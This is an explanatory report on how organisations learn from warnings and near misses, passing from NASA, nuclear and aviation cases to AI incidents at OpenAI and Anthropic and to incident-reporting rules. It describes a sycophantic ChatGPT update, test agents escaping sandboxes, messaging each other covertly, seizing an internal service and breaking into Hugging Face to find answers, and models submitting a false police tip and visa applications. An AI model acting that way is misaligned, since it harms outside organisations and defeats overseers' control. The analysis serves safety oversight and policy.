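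The study most relevant to lasting change is *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), in which Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler analysed errors at pharmaceutical companies over time. Serious errors led a company to focus on safety, and its safety record improved. As time passed, the company shifted its focus to other goals and the improvement faded, until another serious error started the cycle again.

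These studies measure results, and the same result can have different causes. An airline may have fewer accidents in the three years after a crash because it redesigned a procedure, because its pilots were more careful for a while, or because regulators visited more often. Only the redesign would count as embedding. The drug makers' relapse suggests that much of their improvement came from extra attention, since a physical redesign would not wear off as people lost interest. This is uncertain, though, because a company that returns to developing new products will also meet new kinds of error, even if it has forgotten nothing.

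Chance can also imitate learning. Suppose an airline has nine accidents in 18 years and its safety never changes. It averages 0.5 a year. If two of the nine happen to fall in one bad year, the other 17 years average

7 / 17 ≈ 0.41

which is about 18% lower than the overall rate. Anyone who compares the years after the bad one with the airline's average will see an improvement that did not take place. Researchers know about this problem and can allow for some of it. It is also a poor explanation for the difference between the two sorts of near miss, because chance should have affected both of them alike.

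None of the four studies can show which lesson an organisation learned, where it stored the lesson, or who stopped applying it. Answering those questions takes an investigation like the one into *Columbia*, which had access to NASA's emails.

### The case against permanence

Some lessons ought to fade. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* gives General Motors, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation as examples of companies that fell into what James March called a *competence trap*, because they kept to a successful strategy until it began to fail. Even without any outside change, success with a familiar method can keep an organisation from switching to a better one.

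People can fall into this trap while behaving quite sensibly. Suppose the nurses on a ward set their old infusion pump wrongly once in 200 uses. With a new pump, each nurse would make a mistake once in 50 uses for the first 50, and once in 1,000 after that. The ward tries the new pump for two weeks, sees four times as many mistakes, and sends it back. But over a year in which each nurse sets a pump 500 times, the expected number of mistakes per nurse is

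- 500/200 = 2.5 with the old pump
- 50/50 + 450/1,000 = 1.45 with the new one

The ward has rejected the safer pump based on accurate data, and each month that staff practise with the old pump will make the safer one look worse in the next trial.

Argyris and Schön add that people develop an interest in keeping familiar methods. A trainer whose whole course is about the old pump has a reason to defend it that has nothing to do with patients. Some of the critics they discuss go further and claim that much of what organisations learn helps keep things as they are.

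Old safety rules also cause problems, because each takes up time and people learn from the obsolete ones that rules are negotiable. A NASA engineer who saw that three-quarters of the most critical components had waivers could hardly have regarded a waiver as serious.

An organisation therefore has to be able to *unlearn*, which for Argyris and Schön means acquiring information that leads it to drop something it used to know or do. Unlearning differs from forgetting even when the visible result is the same. Operators who stop feeling the pipes because the new couplings make the check pointless have unlearned it. If they stop because the supervisor has left and they are busy, they have forgotten it and are in danger.

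This suggests an answer to the case against permanence, which is to keep the reason for a rule longer than the rule itself. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the booster engineers proposed that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA could have accepted the limit, delayed the flight, and redesigned the joint a few years later. If it had kept only the rule, it would have gone on cancelling launches on cool mornings, or else dropped the limit one day because nobody could defend it. If it had also kept the reason, that the rubber in the old joint might not seal when cold, its engineers would have known to test the new joint in the cold and set a new limit, or none.

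Recording the reason for a rule has a drawback, because a manager who knows why the rule exists can argue that it does not apply this week. NASA had written reasons for accepting both O-ring damage and foam loss, and those reasons made it easier to fly. So it also matters who has the authority to decide that a reason no longer applies. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, a manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot change a safety requirement unless the people responsible for it agree. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a similar arrangement for the shuttle, in which only an independent engineering authority could grant waivers.

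Reviewing old reasons also takes work. NASA would have had to review about six waivers a week to look at each of its 3,233 once every ten years. That would take a small permanent staff, which would be tempting to cut when money is short.

Most organisations have far fewer rules than that, and a useful entry can be short. For the hose coupling, the plant could write, "Fitted because operators choose valves by position and contractors once moved the pipes. Do not remove unless both tanks hold the same liquid."

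## Warnings and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025–2026

OpenAI has twice published an account of how it missed a warning. The first, in May 2025, was about an update to ChatGPT. The second, in August 2026, was about AI agents that broke into another company's systems. In both cases, some OpenAI staff had noticed something odd beforehand.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they seemed to want to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On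 Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other people's, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step known informally as a "vibe check", and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nothing in the launch process measured it.

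The people deciding on the launch therefore knew about the testers' unease, but they gave more weight to the good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was putting those results ahead of the testers' judgement.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI suspects helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in an A/B test of how much people like it. The good A/B result was therefore about as likely if the testers were right as if they were wrong, so it should hardly have counted against them.

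This was an incident rather than a near miss because the launch review failed and the update reached the public. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health but did not describe any specific case of harm.

OpenAI promised several changes to its launch reviews:

- It would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.
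- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.

When OpenAI published this list, it had completed the rollback and was already adding the sycophancy tests. The other items were still plans. The first promise was the biggest change, because it altered what OpenAI would accept as a reason to stop a launch. Only later launches could show whether staff would keep that promise when a release was due.

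### From the first signs to the public announcement

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The dates below are based on the timeline in that report.

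| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test and find that agents are passing messages. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service fails under the agents' activity. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator-level control of it, and take it offline |
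| 5–6 July | Staff rebuild the service, block the route they have found, and tell the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
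| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI had more than six weeks from the first observation to the break-in, and two weeks from the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singles out. OpenAI researchers first described the early-July compromise publicly on 5 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

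OpenAI's discovery on 20 July also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from activity against OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a possible victim. Hugging Face would probably have worked out the connection eventually, because its own investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI.

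The events of late May to early July were near misses for the outside world, but they were incidents for OpenAI because its safeguards had already failed. The administrator-level compromise in particular seems like an event that should prompt an inquiry, and it did prompt a narrow one.

### Who knew, and who did not

By 5 July, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents passing messages to each other. The internal team saw this in late May, and the responders saw it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message-passing or its significance.

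Agents had used an abandoned German website to communicate, and outside researchers found nearly 20,000 of their posts there. In a September letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that these researchers suggest OpenAI learned of this by June and took steps to cut off access.

This case shows why Herbert Simon thought it important to say where in an organisation knowledge is held. On 6 July, some OpenAI staff knew that its agents were cooperating without permission, but the people who led the response did not. Part of the explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which says that behaviour like this did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, so it was not obvious which specialists had to hear about it.

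The responders did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June, and this affected the repair. Within two days they found out how the agents had taken over the service, closed that route and reported the flaw to the maker. This was competent work on a software fault, but the agents had also been trying to get past their restrictions, and closing one route did not address that. When the tests resumed, agents found another way out in about a day. Had the responders known about the earlier events, they would have had good reason to ask why the agents kept trying, and to keep the tests paused until they had an answer.

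*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a late-September New York Times article, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

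The employees are anonymous. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, has seen the emails, but they are not public. Still, the warning closely matches the later failure. OpenAI had an automated system that read the reasoning models write out as they work, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says it did not run this system on the tests that led to the break-in.

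The June decision also provides some of the evidence missing from the argument that AI developers are normalising deviance, because staff noticed an anomaly and judged it tolerable. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI staffer who told Time magazine that, internally, related incidents "have been happening for a while". But one judgement by on-call staff and one anonymous remark are far weaker evidence than the record on the shuttle's O-rings, and neither shows that people at OpenAI had come to expect escapes.

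### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced many remedies, which were at very different stages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, helps to separate the measures that were working by late August from those OpenAI was still building. Every status below is based on OpenAI's own statements.

| Remedy | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning during training and tests | In force from August for agents that use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved |
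| Pausing the activity if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force from August |
| Automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert | Announced |
| Stronger isolation of sandboxes from the internet and from internal systems | Partly in force from August |
| Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Announced |
| Training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible | Under way in August |
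| Pause in training the newest models | In force in August, partly lifted, then in force again in September |
| Process for employees to report misbehaviour by models | In force from 16 September |

Outsiders had checked OpenAI's account of the incident more than its remedies. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour and published their own report. According to Blumenthal, who cites the New York Times, OpenAI set the terms of that study and supplied data from a single week. The reviewers OpenAI named for the remedies in August were its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

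The 30-minute rule may be the most important item in the table. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. This reverses the burden of proof used on the night before the *Challenger* launch. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI applied it to the system that reads agents' reasoning, while the June alert came from an ordinary network security tool. OpenAI was still working out which security signals would require a response, so it is unclear whether the rule would have stopped the June test.

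OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a generous test. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, catching this incident would be little evidence of how it would handle a different one. A lack of alerts was also not the main problem in June, since staff received one two weeks before the break-in and decided to carry on. According to Blumenthal, outside safety researchers have also warned that changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make abuse harder to detect.

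The remedy for impossible tasks deals with something closer to the cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the test's own makers had speculated that a few might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up:

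(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Removing or marking the impossible tasks would be a design change that does not depend on anybody reading an alert. Teaching agents to give up safely is more ambitious and less certain, but it would also help with tasks that nobody knows are impossible.

OpenAI gave up the most by pausing training. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the blog thezvi quotes, that the company had stopped training Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until new safeguards were in place. OpenAI said it had tightened its safeguards partly because of the incident and partly because of what Astra would be able to do. A pause is temporary, so its value for learning depends on whether people use the time to change something and restart only when they have evidence that the change works. In early July OpenAI had restarted its tests two days after discovering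 the compromise, but in August it kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards.

In the second half of September OpenAI disclosed that new isolation measures had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review of past activity had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected. It again paused training of its most advanced models. The second pause is mildly encouraging, because the company accepted another costly delay, this time without waiting for another company to announce a break-in.

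### The employee reporting channel

OpenAI employees had a formal way to raise concerns before the break-in. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a revised policy protecting their right to do so, including on AI safety. Two employees had in any case written directly to executives, who read and rejected their warnings.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced another process, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported together with its first results. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misbehaviour by a model. The report goes to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. As Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* explains, they then assign it to one of three tracks:

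- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within 6 business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12.
- A case that needs a larger investigation, as many involving other organisations will, can take longer.

Unlike Bert Dunn's memo on the Davis-Besse reactor, an OpenAI report now has someone responsible for deciding on it, and usually a deadline. But the deadline is for telling the public, so a company could meet it every time without changing how it runs its tests. Many of the cases in which someone outside the company most needs to know have no fixed deadline.

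OpenAI published six cases at once, the earliest from October 2025, about eleven months before. It described them as a first set, not a full list. The German website episode was one reason for the new process. OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company later said that the episode had not seemed to it to be a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. NASA had similarly discounted falling foam because it was familiar.

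About two weeks after the process began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of them had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge who is right.

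The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was justified. Punitive managers seem to have had this effect on the hospital wards that Amy Edmondson studied. An engineer who reads that three safety researchers lost their jobs over what they told outsiders may not realise that their case was different because the new channel is internal. If reports fell over the next year, it would be hard to tell whether there were fewer problems or staff were less willing to report them.

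In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, moved its staff and gave their work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Spreading the work could make more people responsible for it, but it could also leave nobody who remembers all the lessons from earlier incidents.

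### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic published its first case about ten days after OpenAI's announcement. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three versions of its model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as Expansión's *Anthropic revela que Claude accedió sin permiso a sistemas informáticos* (2026) reports. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

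Spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. If each of the three was a single run, a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99³). Anthropic could find the incidents because the records still existed and it could search all of them. Chemical plants and hospital wards seldom have such complete records.

Reviewers find only the kinds of incident they look for, though. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, some involving American federal, state and local government websites. In one, on 18 July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had not yet announced the results of its July review, which had found intrusions during cybersecurity tests. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the model's instructions prohibited creating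 accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Because Anthropic had not written down that a model under test should send nothing to the police, an automatic comparison of the model's conduct with its instructions would not have flagged the tip.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* quotes the Philadelphia police as calling a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The delay was in fact closer to three months, and it had two parts. According to a White House statement in Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and it told the police in the week of 9 October. If the tip was among those incidents, then

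- for about ten weeks nobody at Anthropic had noticed it
- for roughly another one or two weeks Anthropic knew and the police did not.

The first delay calls for better monitoring and the second for a rule about notifying people. The second delay was much shorter but is harder to excuse, whatever the law required, because a false tip can waste detectives' time from the day it arrives and a phone call would have resolved it.

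Anthropic considers the October cases less severe than some earlier ones, with minimal effects in the real world. It says it has stopped the test process that produced the tip and now restricts some kinds of internet access during testing. These measures would rank fairly high among corrective actions, because a model without an internet connection cannot submit a form, even if its instructions fail to forbid it. They may not last, since some tests need the internet and researchers will ask for exceptions.

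OpenAI notified Hugging Face about nine days after the break-in began, which looks much better than Anthropic's record with the Philadelphia police. But Hugging Face had already found and announced the break-in, whereas the police apparently did not know where the tip had come from and depended entirely on Anthropic to find out and tell them.

The number of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have each admitted is an unreliable basis for ranking the two companies, because each total depends partly on how thoroughly the company searches and how much it publishes. The New York Times counted about a dozen incidents involving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who criticises its safety record, told the newspaper that this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought its rivals were not much better. Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes. There are no published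 reports of Anthropic staff warning their managers beforehand, but staff may have given warnings that journalists have not seen.

### Hindsight or ignored warnings?

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August use the same defence in slightly different words. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which barely admits fault. The summary does admit fault, by saying that they "should have".

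The defence is strongest for the late May observation. Agents have long cheated on tests, and OpenAI trains models on a scale where odd behaviour must turn up constantly. To judge the team fairly, an outsider would need to know how many equally strange things it saw that month that turned out not to matter.

The same applies to the June alert, up to a point. If on-call staff had correctly dismissed two hundred similar alerts, one wrong call would be unremarkable. But they did not need to think that a break-in was likely to justify stopping. Suppose that stopping would have cost a day, and that a break-in would cost OpenAI nothing except the two-week pause in training Astra. Even if a day's delay to one test were as expensive as a day's delay to Astra, stopping would have been worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than

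1/14 ≈ 7%

The staff could not have known in June that a two-week pause would follow, and part of that pause had other causes, so the two-week figure also involves some hindsight. But they did know that the test measured how well a model could break into computers, that OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for it, and that the agents were doing things nobody had asked for. Those facts were enough to show, without hindsight, that such a test could go badly wrong.

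The defence is weakest for the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. By then OpenAI had established that agents had taken control of one of its own services. The people responsible believed they had fixed the fault, and they lacked facts that their colleagues had. This makes the decision easier to understand, but OpenAI was responsible for getting those facts to them.

The employees sent their emails before the break-in, so hindsight could not have shaped them. But a general warning that monitoring is inadequate will seem prophetic after almost any accident, and employees of a fast-growing company probably send many such warnings. The executives' reported reply matters more than the warning. According to the newspaper, instead of arguing that the monitoring was adequate, they answered that the schedule came first, which is a plain example of production pressure.

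Most of these warnings were not simply ignored, however. In 2025 the people deciding on the launch heard the testers and overruled them. In June 2026 the responders investigated an alert and misjudged it. The May observation seems never to have reached the people who led the July response. These failures need different remedies, and a better reporting channel would have helped mainly with the last.

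### How far the two OpenAI cases can be compared

In both the 2025 sycophancy case and the 2026 Hugging Face incident, staff noticed behaviour that no routine check covered, and the work went ahead. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process in 2025, and it did not run its reasoning monitor on the hacking tests in 2026. These similarities alone do not prove that OpenAI had forgotten the lesson of 2025.

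But OpenAI could have kept all its 2025 promises and still had the break-in, because those promises were about launches. The model that did most of the damage in 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch review at which anyone could have blocked it. The people in charge were also different. In 2025 they were those who approve products, and in July 2026 they were those who respond to security incidents.

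NASA is a better comparison. It fixed the joint that had destroyed *Challenger* but did not apply the broader lesson to foam. After a failed launch, OpenAI likewise drew a lesson only about launches. The broader lesson, that an experienced person's unease can be a reason to stop even when the measurements look fine, would have been just as useful to the on-call staff in June 2026.

Later launches are a fairer test of the 2025 promises. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although it had disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This was the kind of decision it had promised to make, but it came ten weeks after the break-in was announced, while a senator was demanding answers and reporters were looking for further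 incidents. A launch in a year with less outside scrutiny will be a better test.

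## Reporting rules for AI developers and learning between companies

Soon after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had also got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic apparently knew where to look because of OpenAI's incident, but it could learn only from what OpenAI made public. Other developers seem to have learned nothing from the warnings that OpenAI staff saw between late May and early July, because OpenAI did not share them.

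A simple example shows how much sharing could be worth. Suppose five developers have the same hidden fault in their test environments. The first time the fault shows itself at a company, there is a 10% chance of an accident and a 90% chance of a near miss, and either way the company fixes it. If they all keep quiet, the chance that at least one of them has an accident is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If the first company to find the fault tells the other four, and they all fix it in time, the chance is only 10%.

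### How nuclear plants and airlines share lessons

After the accident at Three Mile Island, whose operators had never received the lesson from Davis-Besse, American nuclear companies set up an exchange of this kind in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO collects reports of events at American plants, picks out the significant ones and sends every plant an analysis with recommendations. Teams that include staff from other plants then visit each site to check whether it has acted on them. INPO keeps its ratings of plants confidential, but the companies' mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums, so a company that ignores a lesson can end up paying more for insurance.

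A discovery at another plant later helped Davis-Besse itself. In early 2001 engineers at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina with the same make of reactor, found dangerous cracks in the nozzles on a reactor head. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the company that most needed the lesson, asked for more time, and the NRC let it run Davis-Besse until mid-February 2002. The inspection that followed revealed the football-sized cavity. Without the warning from Oconee, the plant might have run for longer with only the steel lining holding.

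Aviation relies more on independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the FAA, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the crew. It can investigate near misses as well as crashes, and it publishes its findings. In February 2023, a FedEx cargo plane landing in fog at Austin, Texas, came within about 200 feet of a Southwest airliner taking off from the same runway. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB investigated and published a full report, which any airline or airport could read. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one it receives.

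Flying and nuclear power became safer for many reasons, so neither system proves that companies learn from each other's near misses. Some of the most direct evidence comes from banking. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*, studied whether American commercial banks' troubles helped other banks survive. They found evidence that banks learned both from banks that failed and from banks that nearly failed but recovered, though the value of the experience depended on where it came from.

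The result for near-failures is better evidence of learning, because a bank that recovers keeps its customers, whereas one that collapses leaves customers behind, which could help its neighbours survive even if they learn nothing. However, a bank's balance sheet is far easier for outsiders to read than an AI developer's test logs, so other banks could see a near-failure without anyone reporting it.

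### What developers have to report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. INPO does information sharing, but the laws on AI mostly require incident reporting.

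These were the main rules for the largest developers in December 2026:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Internal testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only under the deception trigger | Yes, if a trigger applies |
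| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Not spelled out, though OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face |
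| White House task force | "Incidents", which it has not defined | Immediately | The task force, those affected and the public | Not stated | Yes, judging by the cases that prompted it |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets very high thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The duty to report covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model that reaches the same ability with less computing is not covered. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could describe a danger before anything goes wrong, but only if the developer has recognised it.

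The reports California receives are exempt from its public records law, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. Each year it must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary could show, for example, that three incidents involved loss of control, but it would be much less useful to an engineer at another company who needs technical details, such as which connection somebody left open.

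In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. This is a reasonable defence of a first law if the law produces that evidence. A high reporting threshold is a problem for that purpose because near misses are far more common than catastrophes and provide most of the evidence.

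The European code requires more detail. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises it in an assessment of developers' safety practices. A company that has signed the code must describe the chain of events, the root cause and its corrective actions. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is closer to an investigation than to a notice, though the company carries it out itself.

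The White House demand is the broadest of the four and the least precise. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic told the government that its models had misused official websites during tests. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up, replied that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately and fix them. They called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not explain how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

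The task force held its first official meeting six days later and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. Until it exists, companies have to guess whether an agent that left its sandbox but touched nothing outside it counts as an incident.

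### Testing the thresholds on Hugging Face

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four triggers clearly were not met, since nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

The fourth trigger is less clear. It applies when a model uses deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not require harm, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring that behaviour out. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, but not hacking of the sandbox itself or of another company, so the exclusion might not have applied. But escaping a sandbox does not necessarily involve deception, and people can disagree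 about how much the break-in raised the risk of catastrophe. These judgements give a developer plenty of room to decide that it has nothing to report.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences to argue for a legal duty to report threats to national security. The duty would apply only after deployment, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

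Reporting deadlines matter too. If California's 15-day rule had covered the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's responders found agents passing messages, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already breaking into Hugging Face. For the agents' takeover of an internal service, which responders discovered by 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the reports would have been due on 30 June and 8 July. Only the 30 June deadline would have fallen before the agents got out again.

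Even a report on 30 June would not have warned Hugging Face, because nobody yet knew that it was a target. The report might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Whoever wrote it would have had to record what the agents had done and whether it had happened before, and might have found the team that saw the same behaviour in May. The responders in July did not have that information.

The break-in changed some minds about the law. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would have covered the tests that OpenAI left unmonitored, but it concerned monitoring rather than reporting. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revive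 parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### The federal agencies' voluntary practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The practices are voluntary but, unlike the laws, they define a near miss.

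The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. In a *control near-miss*, no such incident occurs, but one was about to happen or was reasonably foreseeable, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A control incident need not harm anyone outside the company, so many events ordinarily called near misses, because only luck prevented serious harm, are incidents under the federal definition.

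One of Anthropic's October disclosures shows how the definition works. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this looks much like a control incident. The case involved no hacking, so a rule written for ordinary cyberattacks would probably have missed it.

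The definition leaves out cases in which an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. This makes sense for studying why agents disobey, but the difference may not matter to a company whose files an agent has deleted.

The practices on recovery apply directly to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July. Before it resumes, a developer should pause similar agents, look for parallel failures and check that its monitors and shutdown controls work. It should also confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. This last check could have misled OpenAI, because its staff had already closed the route they had found. A replay might well have ended with the agents contained, but the real agents found a different route in about a day. The agencies' advice to expect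 agents to find gaps frequently, and to have leaders accept the remaining risk before a restart, would have been more useful.

After meeting any legal duties, companies can send reports of incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. NIST also plans a group in which organisations would exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If that group circulates near misses with enough technical detail, it could become something like INPO's exchange, though without the visiting teams.

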